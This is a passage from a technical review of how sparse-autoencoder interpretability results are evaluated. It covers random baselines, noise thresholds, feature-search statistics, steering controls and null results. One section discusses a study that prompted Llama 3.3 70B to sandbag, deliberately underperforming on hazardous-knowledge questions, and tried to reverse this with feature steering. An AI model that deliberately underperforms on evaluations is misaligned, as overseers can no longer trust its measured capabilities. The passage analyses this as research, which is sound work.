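The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at causal editing, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Over all models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Saying that the baselines "match" it is therefore too strong, although the gaps are smaller than most people would have guessed.

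A tie would also be hard to interpret, because each baseline still learns a great deal. The frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder, which is the only part that the description and probing tests use. Its good probing score therefore comes from features that training taught when to activate, and only their directions are random. The researchers also drew those directions to have the same covariance as real activations. With directions drawn uniformly instead, probing accuracy was 0.669.

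The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for descriptions and probing because its activation patterns are mostly random. It does worse, with a probing accuracy of 0.638 and a description score above 0.7 for only about 30% of its features. That percentage is still surprisingly high, given that the encoder learned only its thresholds.

The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction d of length 1 that has cosine similarity 0.8 with its random start r has the form

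d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is a direction at right angles to r that training can choose freely. The squared length divides into 0.64 from r and 0.36 from u, so up to 36% of it may be learned. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions a random r is almost perpendicular to any given concept. Training can therefore point u at the concept, which gives d a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. If all 73,728 directions were purely random, the closest one would reach only about 0.09.

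Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept lying within the region open to any of these directions is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. That rules out a feature that matches the concept exactly, but a similarity of 0.6 remains possible and may be enough for an edit to work. Their results give some support to this. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the learnable share fell from 36% to 19% and 10%, and the causal-editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. These drops in score are within the noise, but the drop to 0.562 when the decoder was frozen from the same kind of initialization is not. Probing accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because probing doesn't use the decoder.

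Some of the ties occur because the causal-editing test barely worked on the layers involved. On Llama, one frozen-decoder run seems to have failed completely, since it explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5. Yet it scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. Every SAE on that layer, and on the later Gemma layer, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

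The results support a narrower conclusion than the headline. A good score on these tests doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions, since SAEs with random or mostly random directions can also get one. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluation methods, not judging SAEs. They also ran a synthetic experiment that addresses feature recovery directly, which belongs with the tests of recovery. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper. It sensibly advises anyone proposing a new SAE to train the three baselines alongside it, use several seeds, and report the gap on each test.

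### Training an SAE on a model that has learned nothing

A fully trained SAE can also get a good score without having found anything the language model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by randomising the language model rather than the SAE. The study used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version of the model had its weights from before training. Two others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of these also randomised the embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, while the other kept the trained embeddings. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it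 appeared.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It was then given passages with marked tokens and predicted from the description whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower.

Descriptions of a random model's features can be accurate. A random model still receives the same vector every time the word "span" appears, and its layers transform that vector without erasing it. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. If the input is a sparse mixture x = Dz, a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse mixture in new directions. An SAE can find those directions, and "the word 'span'" will accurately describe one of the features,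 but this does not show that the model learned it. Random layers may also make activations sparser than the input was, and the paper does not establish which effect matters more.

A different measurement, the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. A feature active only on "span" has entropy 0, and one active equally on eight tokens has entropy ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones, whose features mostly activated on one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token features in their own shuffled model in 2023. High entropy doesn't by itself show that a feature is good, though, because features in the noise control also had high entropy.

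According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the description procedure partly explained them. This account is second-hand, but it fits the evidence, because a feature that responds to one word can easily pass a test made of strong activations and random passages. Other kinds of tests can distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others in which SAEs found much more chess structure in a trained model than in a random one. They also say that SAEs may well capture things in trained models that are absent from random ones, but that average description scores don't show this.

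The baselines answer different questions, so the right one depends on the claim:

| Baseline | What is random | What is still learned | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE | Encoder and decoder | Nothing in the SAE | The score doesn't require a trained SAE |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | Encoder | The score doesn't require learned directions |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions | Thresholds and decoder | The score doesn't require learned activation patterns |
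| Randomised model | The language model | The whole SAE | The score doesn't require a model that has learned anything |

A poor baseline can also make SAEs look worse than they are. Researchers had found that SAE reconstruction errors disturbed a model's output far more than random changes did. In the workshop paper *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, the errors no longer looked abnormal when compared with a better kind of random change.

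### How large a gap has to be

Running the same test twice on the same SAE gives slightly different scores, because the test samples features, texts and probe settings at random. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times, with different seeds, on a public SAE with about 65,000 features. He used the spread in scores to work out how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be more than noise.

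Suppose single runs have standard deviation σ. The difference between two runs has standard deviation √2 × σ, and if the SAEs are equally good it stays within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, 95% of the time. With only five runs the estimate of σ, written s, is itself uncertain, so 1.96 has to rise to 2.78, the matching value from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

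Averaging several runs for each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin gives thresholds of about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but his formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s.

This is how the gaps that Korznikov and colleagues headline compare with the thresholds for single runs:

| Score | Best baseline | Fully trained | Gap | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.016 |
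| Probing, best feature | 0.692 | 0.721 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Causal editing | 0.728 | 0.720 | −0.008 | 0.004 |

If we take the thresholds at face value, the trained SAE has better descriptions by more than noise, the probing gap could be noise, and the baseline is better at causal editing by more than noise. All three conclusions are uncertain because the thresholds come from a different SAE and a different set-up.

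The description threshold assumes 1,000 sampled features per SAE, but the comparison with the baselines used 200. With 200 features, the standard deviation should grow by a factor of √5, from 0.004 to about 0.009, which is close to the 0.010 Chanin measured with that many features. This raises the threshold to about 0.035, so the gap of 0.03 is no longer reliable. The probing gap, however, could become reliable. The standard deviation for probing was 0.004 on the SAE with 16,000 features, instead of 0.009, which would lower the threshold to about 0.016, less than the gap.

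The causal-editing verdict fails for a more basic reason, which is that its threshold is based on rerunning the test on one SAE. Reruns changed the score by about 0.001, but over the three seeds in the baseline study the standard deviation was 0.049 for the fully trained SAE and 0.038 for the soft-frozen one. Most of that extra variation presumably comes from retraining the SAE. A threshold based on reruns can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but to show that one training method is better, a researcher has to train several SAEs with each method.

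Applying the wider spread to probing gives a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.08 for the trained SAE's advantage. This doesn't establish that training the decoder helps on this test, and three seeds are too few to show that the baseline is as good.

Chanin found the same difficulty with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one training setting. He trained each variant with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On single-feature probing, a different variant scored best with each seed. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the best score may be due to the seed rather than the design.

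Larger tests can reliably detect smaller differences. The sae-probes version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five, and its minimum reliable difference for a single feature is 0.004 instead of 0.035. Apart from plain reconstruction, it was the most reliable test in the audit, but it was still poor at distinguishing similar SAEs.

### Two tests that can reward worse SAEs

A test can give repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin recommends dropping two SAEBench tests for that reason. Both tests ablate features and measure the effect on a probe.

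Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained to predict, say, profession from texts in which profession and gender always go together. The tester ablates the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's lost accuracy returns on balanced texts. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each profession. The tester ablates the N features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more its accuracy drops than that of the others.

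Chanin trained four different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests on checkpoints saved during training. With N = 500, both scores fell as training continued, even though reconstruction kept improving. At N = 10, the usual setting, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. These declines are suspicious but not conclusive, since more training could make features worse in ways that reconstruction doesn't measure, as absorption does.

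The stronger evidence comes from synthetic activations, where the underlying features are known. There, 35 SAEs could be ranked by how closely their decoder directions matched the true features, and that ranking could be compared with each test's. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. For probing, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs had room to represent at least partly. For TPP, it was −0.03 at the usual setting. For SCR, it was 0.65 at the usual setting but −0.64 with N = 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at N = 10, SCR ranked an artificial SAE made of exactly the right features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

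The audit doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that, with a perfect SAE, ablating one feature would be enough to remove a simple concept, but the test ablates ten or 500. The extra ablations would then remove features that the probe uses for something else.

These results come from one author, one language model for the training runs and one main synthetic model. He reports that SCR's correlation with the truth varied from 0.90 to −0.10 between variants of the synthetic model, and says noise can't explain the difference. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, so a difference that large could easily be chance. The case against the two tests doesn't depend on this result.

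### Searching thousands of features for one that fits

Researchers usually start with a concept and search for the feature that fits it best. Suppose someone searches 65,000 features for ones related to sentiment and keeps every feature with p below 0.001. Even if none is related to sentiment, about 65 (65,000 × 0.001) will pass by chance. If the search returns 85 features, roughly three quarters may be flukes.

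The highest correlation found by searching many features will also overstate the true one. With 200 labelled texts, the correlation between an unrelated feature and the label typically strays about 0.07 from zero. Among 65,000 unrelated features that are independent of each other, the highest correlation will reach about 0.3 by chance, which would look like a finding if only that feature had been tested.

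The simplest remedy is held-out selection, in which the researcher picks the feature using one set of texts and measures it on a separate set. A correlation that arose by chance will drop to around zero, while a real one will keep most of its strength. The researcher must also choose the activation threshold and any steering strength before looking at the second set.

A permutation test is useful when there is too little data to divide. The researcher shuffles the labels among the texts, repeats the entire search, and records the best correlation. Doing this 999 times shows how strong the best correlation can be when no feature is related to the label. If nine of the 999 shuffled results equal or beat the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. Repeating the entire search accounts for its size and for features that overlap. The researcher has to shuffle labels between whole documents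 because neighbouring tokens are too similar to count as separate evidence.

Both methods control the number of false hits indirectly. The knockoff method, which Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied to SAEs, aims to limit the share of false hits among the features it selects. For every real feature, it generates a fake one that has the same correlations with the other features but was made without using the labels. A classifier then trains on the real and fake features together. Each real feature gets a score

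W = |weight of the real feature| − |weight of its fake|.

If a feature adds nothing, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its fake, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of flukes at or below 10%, the method uses the smallest cutoff t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

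Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features from a layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The calculated cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed. If the method's assumptions hold, at most about 13 of these should be flukes on average across runs, though a single run could contain more.

The paper goes too far in saying that the other 75% carry no relevant signal. The method limits false hits, but a useful feature can still miss the cutoff because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The 10% limit on false hits may not hold either. The fake features come from a normal distribution, while SAE features are mostly exactly zero, so the classifier could treat the two differently even when neither is useful. Enkhbayar used one random seed and reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on its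 training data. Drawing new fakes and checking the chosen features on unseen reviews would be an easy next step.

None of these methods can detect a wrong description, such as "reasoning" for a feature that responds to "wait", because the correlation is real and will also appear in new data. A result that holds on held-out data can be reported as "We searched 65,000 features on half of the texts, and the best one had a correlation of 0.21 with the label on the other half." Readers need the number of features searched to judge how much chance affected the choice of feature.

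## Testing whether editing a feature changes the model's behaviour

Researchers test the effect of changing a feature by ablating or steering it while the model runs and comparing the output with what the model writes without the edit. A correlation can't show this effect, even if it holds on new data. A reliable difference between the outputs supports the claim that editing the feature changes the output. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether the model uses the feature to produce that output on ordinary text.

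### What to decide in advance

An editing experiment involves many choices, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the outputs can usually find some combination that seems to work. It is better to write these down first:

- **The edit.** Ablation suits a claim about what the feature's normal activity contributes, and it does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. Steering suits a claim about control, because it can add the feature's direction anywhere.
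- **The place.** This means the layer and the tokens: the prompt, the answer or both.
- **The strength.** Readers can interpret it most easily as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, or relative to the length of the activation vector.
- **The prompts.** Some should be ones where the researcher expects an effect, and some should be ones where they don't.
- **The outcome.** For example, "the answer contains a disclaimer", along with who or what decides whether it does.
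- **The number of samples**, and the smallest change that would matter.

If the strength needs tuning, the researcher should tune it on prompts that are not part of the test.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

An SAE splits an activation exactly into h = b + Dz + e, where e is the reconstruction error. To edit the features, we replace z with z' and leave b and e alone, which gives h' = b + Dz' + e. Subtracting the original equation removes b and e:

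h' = h + D(z' − z)

So there is no need to pass the reconstruction on to the rest of the model. It is enough to add the change to the original activation. For one feature with activation z and decoder direction d, the common edits are:

- ablation to zero: h' = h − zd
- steering by an amount c: h' = h + cd
- holding the feature at a value v: h' = h + (v − z)d

Some experiments pass on the edited reconstruction, b + Dz', instead. This equals h + D(z' − z) − e, so the later layers receive the edit and lose the error at the same time. If F is the measured outcome, the total change is

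F(b + Dz') − F(h) = [F(b + Dz') − F(b + Dz)] + [F(b + Dz) − F(h)]

The right-hand bracket is the damage from poor reconstruction, which happens even without an edit. The left-hand bracket is the effect of the edit on a model already running on the reconstruction. This may differ from the edit's effect on the intact model.

Passing on the reconstruction can be misleading, as the sour restaurant review shows. The review's activation is (1.3, 1.6) and its reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6). Suppose the later layers answer "avoid" only when the two numbers add up to more than 2.85. Feature 1 is inactive on this review, so ablating it should change nothing, and with the error-preserving edit nothing changes. If we pass on the reconstruction instead, the reconstruction error lowers the total from 2.9 to 2.8 and flips the answer to "go".

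The reconstruction error can be large on the tokens being studied even when the SAE reconstructs most text well. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, trained nine SAEs that each explained over 98.8% of the variance on held-out text. On tokens that contained personal data, the error was between 2% and 14% of the activation's length for seven of them, but 36% and 39% for the other two. Experiments that have to run the model on reconstructions should therefore use the unedited reconstruction as the baseline.

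### Controls and the explanations they test

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| No edit, sampled as often as the edited run | The model would have written this anyway |
| Random directions of the same size, on the same tokens | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| Unrelated active features from the same SAE | Any direction the model uses has the effect |
| Several strengths, positive and negative | The result is peculiar to one extreme setting |
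| Unrelated tasks | The edit changes everything, including the outcome |
| Coherence of the text | The score changed because the text fell apart |

Random directions and unrelated features are both worth including as controls, because they can give different results. Suppose steering an "apology" feature raises the share of answers that apologise from 10% to 60%. If steering along random directions gives 12% but steering unrelated features gives 55%, the edit has a much larger effect than a random one, but the "apology" label explains little of that effect. For ablations, the unrelated features have to be active on the same prompts, since ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

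The number of control directions also limits how low the p-value can go. If a feature has a larger effect than all B random control directions, the p-value is 1/(B + 1). With three controls it can't be lower than 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

### Repeating Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the results of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using public SAEs for all 32 layers.

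The basic results held up. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee-related text in English, German and Japanese, and it activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. At a steering coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At −2, it no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes from Brazil. Steering with features for regret, hypothetical statements and lists, at coefficients between 5 and 15, also changed the model's output as their labels suggested.

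Other features were harder to control:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 the grammar began to fail.
- A feature labelled with pigeons made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird, at 2, 5 and 10.
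- A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". At −20, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket".

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Anthropic had reported that steering 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 barely changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge. But Ronge and colleagues point out that the score would also stay the same if steering had no effect on the model.

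They chose these examples to show that failures are easy to find, so we can't use them to estimate how common failures are. Each one also seems to be a single continuation, sampled at temperature 0.5 with a fixed seed. At that temperature, a model may well name baseball on one run and soccer on the next without any edit, so the soccer result might have nothing to do with the tennis feature. Either repeated samples or edits along random directions would settle this.

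The paper also describes its edit in two ways. In the main text, the coefficient multiplies the feature's current activation, so z becomes (1 + c)z and the edit does nothing where the feature is inactive. In the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the feature's direction, so the edit applies everywhere. Anyone trying to repeat the coffee result would need to know which description is correct.

### One feature at several strengths

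*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tested features more systematically, varying the strength and direction of the edit and the number of features edited together.

One of their features, in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it activated most on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added multiples of the feature's direction at every token while the model answered eight questions about itself, 12 times each. For scale, the activation vectors on their prompts had an average length of 1,577.

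| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply produced them. At +500 the model often switched to a contemplative voice and wrote about pondering the nature of thought. The researchers conclude that one direction can produce two voices, and that the label describes only one of them.

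On Qwen, however, most of the new voice is repeated text. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, compared with 89 without the edit. An intact answer has no repeated five-word sequence, and more than 60% of its words are distinct.

The result is cleaner on Gemma 2 2B, where steering a similar feature to −200 raised the share of answers written in a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The paper describes the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but 61.1% of the answers still contained one, down from 97.2%. The sample is also small, with 36 answers to three prompts, but it is enough to show that the label didn't predict what steering would do.

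Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then applied a rule they had fixed in advance to 50 features on Qwen. It flagged one more possible switch, which they rejected after reading the text. This doesn't mean that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text has already started to break down at the strengths that change its style.

### Broken text that detectors miss

Steering studies often check for broken text with a few simple rules. The rules in this study flag an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row. An answer that repeated the sentence "I ponder the nature of thought." any number of times would not be flagged.

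The type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, is a better signal of this kind of failure. The invented answer has 6 distinct words out of 12, a ratio of 0.5, and the ratio keeps falling as the answer repeats. When the researchers amplified three features together in Qwen, the simple rules flagged none of the answers, even though none was intact and the ratio was 35% of its normal value.

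Scoring text by how well the unedited model predicts it can miss repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The type-token ratio can miss random words, because they are very diverse. Editing one set of features produced text with 117% of the normal ratio, although the simple rules flagged 54.2% of it. Researchers therefore need both kinds of check, and should also read a sample of answers without knowing which came from the edited model.

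Broken text can also look like a real effect. With another Qwen feature at +1000, 88.9% of answers were loops or nonsense. The share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary fell from 48.6% without the edit to 1.4%, which made the feature seem to suppress that vocabulary.

### Editing three features together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also edited three Qwen features at once: the self-disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Subtracting all three directions, each multiplied by 500, turned some recipes into templates filled with meaningless codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". Subtracting a single direction at the same scale left unrelated tasks intact.

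That comparison isn't fair to the single feature, because three directions add up to a larger edit. The three are nearly at right angles, so their sum has length 1.91 and the joint edit has size 500 × 1.91, or about 955. These are the rates at which the codes appeared for edits of about that size:

| Edit | Answers with codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
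| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 |

The 95% interval is 4.8% to 18.7% for the three features and 0.1% to 0.5% for the random directions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These intervals are too narrow because answers to the same prompt aren't independent. But the difference is just as clear on the recipe prompt alone, with 4 of 12 for the features and 2 of 400 for the random directions.

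Editing the three features caused a distinctive kind of damage, but not more damage than editing random directions or the unrelated sets. The detector matches the particular codes that the joint edit happened to produce, so it finds fewer of them elsewhere, and the counts of 7 and 6 should not be read as totals of damaged answers. The general rules for broken text flagged 4.2% of answers for the three features, 8.5% for random directions and between 8.3% and 54.2% for the unrelated sets.

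The paper also calls the features "individually substitutable but jointly necessary" for writing coherent content. Testing whether features are necessary means removing them, but subtracting 500 pushed the model far outside its normal range. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective answers than on ordinary tasks, and it should be almost inactive on a recipe, so ablating it there would change very little. Ablating all three features would be a better test.

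Some of the joint effect also comes from the size of the edit alone. Amplifying the three features put philosophical words into 89% of answers to unrelated tasks, while amplifying only the philosophy feature at the same coefficient put them into none. Making the single-feature edit as large as the joint one raised this to 56%. On Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features broke 5 of 24 answers, and an equally large edit to one feature broke 3 of 24. Edits in random directions broke none of 120. So the direction of an edit clearly matters, but the evidence that features must be edited together is weaker.

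### Suppressing personal data

A model can memorise names or email addresses from its training data and repeat them. PrivacyScalpel (Frikha et al., 2025) edits SAE features to prevent this, and reportedly cut email leakage from 5.15% to zero with little loss of performance. Researchers usually measure the success of such an edit by the fall in the log-probability that the model assigns to the true data. Lee and colleagues asked whether this fall shows that the edit targeted the right feature.

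They fine-tuned three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on synthetic medical notes, each ending with a name, patient number, phone number and email address. They tested 36 cases, covering every combination of three models, three layers and four kinds of data. In each case, they chose the feature whose edit lowered the log-probability most on ten records, then tested it on 50 other records in nine prompt formats. The edit, h' = h − 2zd, changes the feature's activation from z to −z rather than to zero, and keeps the reconstruction error.

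Each control edit had the same size as the feature edit on the same tokens, but pointed in a random direction. The researchers call these controls "coherence-matched" because each control's direction stays the same from token to token, as a feature's does. The term does not refer to the coherence of the text.

In 17 of the 36 cases, the edit lowered the average log-probability by at least 0.3, which would normally count as a success. Only one case also met the other three criteria. These required the true data to fall far enough in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the effect to be at least five times that of the random directions on both measures. Three cases show what the controls add:

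| Case | Chosen feature | Random directions | Other features with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Gemma layer 20 | −2.81 | −7.52 | 20 of 20 |
| Names, Llama layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | 14 of 20 |
| Names, Llama layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | 0 of 20 |

On Gemma, the edit works less well than a random one, so its apparent success probably comes from disrupting the model in general. At layer 8 of Llama, editing the feature works better than editing random directions but less well than editing most other features from the same SAE, which a study with only random directions would have missed. The feature at layer 16 passes all the checks, and editing it changed accuracy on three question-answering tests by at most one point. Two edits that failed the checks lowered accuracy by between 12 and 34 points.

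The count of one in 36 depends on a strict threshold. If an effect only has to be twice that of a random direction, three cases pass. Many of the remaining features could still have a small specific effect. The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on the threshold, because a fall in log-probability alone isn't enough to show that the feature was the right one to edit.

A follow-up experiment adds less than the paper suggests. The researchers chose features by how often they were active, and report that 97% of 150 candidates were indistinguishable from random directions. But they divided the memorisation effect that remained after editing each feature by the effect that remained after a random edit, and counted any ratio between 0.5 and 2 as indistinguishable. For emails on Llama, the effect was 3.560 before the edit and 3.559 after a random one. If editing a feature removed a third of the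 effect, the ratio would be 0.67 and the feature would still count as indistinguishable from random.

### An emoticon feature that seemed to undo sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes an attempt to reverse it in Llama 3.3 70B, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The model got 58.6% right normally and 15.6% when prompted to underperform. The researchers steered 15 features at four strengths each and measured recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that came back.

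Suppressing a feature labelled as intentional misrepresentation of true capability recovered 24.7%, but two features that the researchers had included as unrelated controls gave similar results. Amplifying a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, and suppressing a feature for word problems about random selection recovered 26.3%, the best result. The 24.7% recovery is therefore weak evidence that the labelled feature was behind the sandbagging.

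Converting these figures back into accuracy suggests a simple explanation:

| Feature | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random-selection word problems | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Intentional misrepresentation | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25.0% |

The questions have four options, so guessing would give an average score of 25%. With 1,000 questions, guessing would usually score between about 22% and 28%, a range that includes all three results. The sandbagging model scored below chance because it was avoiding the right answers. An edit that disrupted this avoidance and left the model guessing would "recover" about 22% of its performance without restoring any knowledge. The post says that steering may only have added noise.

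Measuring the edited model's accuracy only on questions the model normally answers correctly would be more informative. The misrepresentation feature's result came from one of 60 combinations of feature and strength, so it would need repeating on new questions even if it had been well above chance.

### Comparing edits that disturb the model equally

Edits of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) addresses this by comparing edits with matched side effects. The paper tested the method on steering directions made from pairs of contrasting examples, not on SAE features, but it applies to both.

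They measure side effects with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For each direction, they compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit on neutral prompts, and adjust the strength until the average divergence is about 0.1. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the strength. So if editing a feature at strength 4 gives a divergence of 0.1 and editing a random direction at the same strength gives 0.025, the random direction needs a strength of about 8 for a fair comparison.

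The main test used a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. It moved the score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions did as well, but on average they moved the score by 1.12, or 26.5% as much. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so effects that depend on the direction's sign should cancel out in this average. Almost any disturbance of this size would therefore probably move the score by about 1.12, and without controls, researchers would have credited that part of the effect to the chosen direction.

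A direction can outperform random directions without being the only one that works. Other directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the tested one had 73% of its effect. Luo and colleagues also built 320 controls from the same example pairs with the labels flipped at random. Four of these outperformed the tested direction, so it failed their strict test, but all four had a similarity above 0.8 to it and were hardly unrelated controls. Researchers testing SAE features should likewise report how similar each control feature is to the tested one.

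Off-target prompts revealed another problem. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the edit raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also lowered the score when the user was right. The edit seems to have made the models contradict users rather than answer more accurately, and testing only on mistaken users would have missed this.

Applied to an SAE feature, the procedure would be:

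1. Choose neutral prompts and a target divergence.
2. Set the strength of the feature and of every control to reach that target, using only the neutral prompts.
3. Record each control's effect and its similarity to the feature.
4. Test the opposite edit, and report scores, accuracy and off-target effects separately.
5. Before reporting a failure, show that the test can detect an effect of known size.

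### When nothing changes

A null result limits how large an effect can be, but it can't show that there is none. Suppose an edit changes the outcome with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no change in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 60 trials shows a change, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of change is 4.9%. An edit that changes one answer in 100 would show no change in 60 trials about 55% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval puts the upper limit at about 6%. With the same interval, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's result of 0 in 45 for the single philosophy feature is consistent with a rate of up to 7.9%, and their 0 in 360 for the unrelated sets with a rate of up to 1.1%. Getting the one-sided limit below 1% takes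 299 trials with no changes.

These limits assume independent trials. If the 60 answers come from six prompts and all answers to a prompt behave the same way, there are only six independent trials, and the limit rises to 39%.

The limits also apply only to events that never occurred in the sample. If 20 of 60 answers contain a disclaimer without the edit and 20 of 60 contain one with it, the measured change is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −17 to +17 percentage points. Detecting a small change in a common outcome takes many more samples.

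A null result can also have a trivial cause. At layer 24 of Llama, the features that Lee and colleagues had chosen for phone numbers and emails were inactive on the test records, so editing them did nothing. Researchers should check that the feature was active or that steering noticeably changed the activations. They should also check that the same set-up can detect a known effect. Even if these checks pass, an ablation may show no effect because another part of the model compensated for it.

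### How to word the result

The numbers in these examples are invented, except for the 5% limit.

| What the researcher found | Wording the result allows |
|---|---|
| The outcome changed compared with no edit | "Adding 5 times the feature's maximum activation at layer 12 raised the share of answers with a disclaimer from 10% to 40%. We did not test whether other edits do the same." |
| The change was also larger than with matched controls, the text stayed coherent and unrelated tasks were unaffected | "The effect was larger than for any of 99 random directions and 20 unrelated features with the same off-target divergence. It is specific to this feature among the directions we tested." |
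| The outcome never occurred, and the set-up could detect a known effect | "We detected no effect in 60 independent trials, which leaves room for a true rate of up to about 5%." |

A specific effect at one strength doesn't justify saying that the feature "controls" a behaviour, and steering alone can't show that the feature is "necessary" for it. None of these results is enough to claim that the feature has no effect.

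## Testing whether the edit reveals the model's own computation

An edit can change the output reliably and specifically, yet work through a mechanism that the unedited model never uses. In one version of the restaurant example, steering the complaint feature to 4 flipped the answer only because it pushed the service coordinate outside the range that ordinary reviews produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the problem can occur even when the edit keeps values within their ordinary range.

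### How a patch can open an unused route

Their edits are activation patches. A researcher runs the model on one input, records an activation g, and copies part of it into the activation h of a run on another input. Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

h' = h + (v·g − v·h)v

The component along v now has its value from the other run, and everything at right angles to v stays the same.

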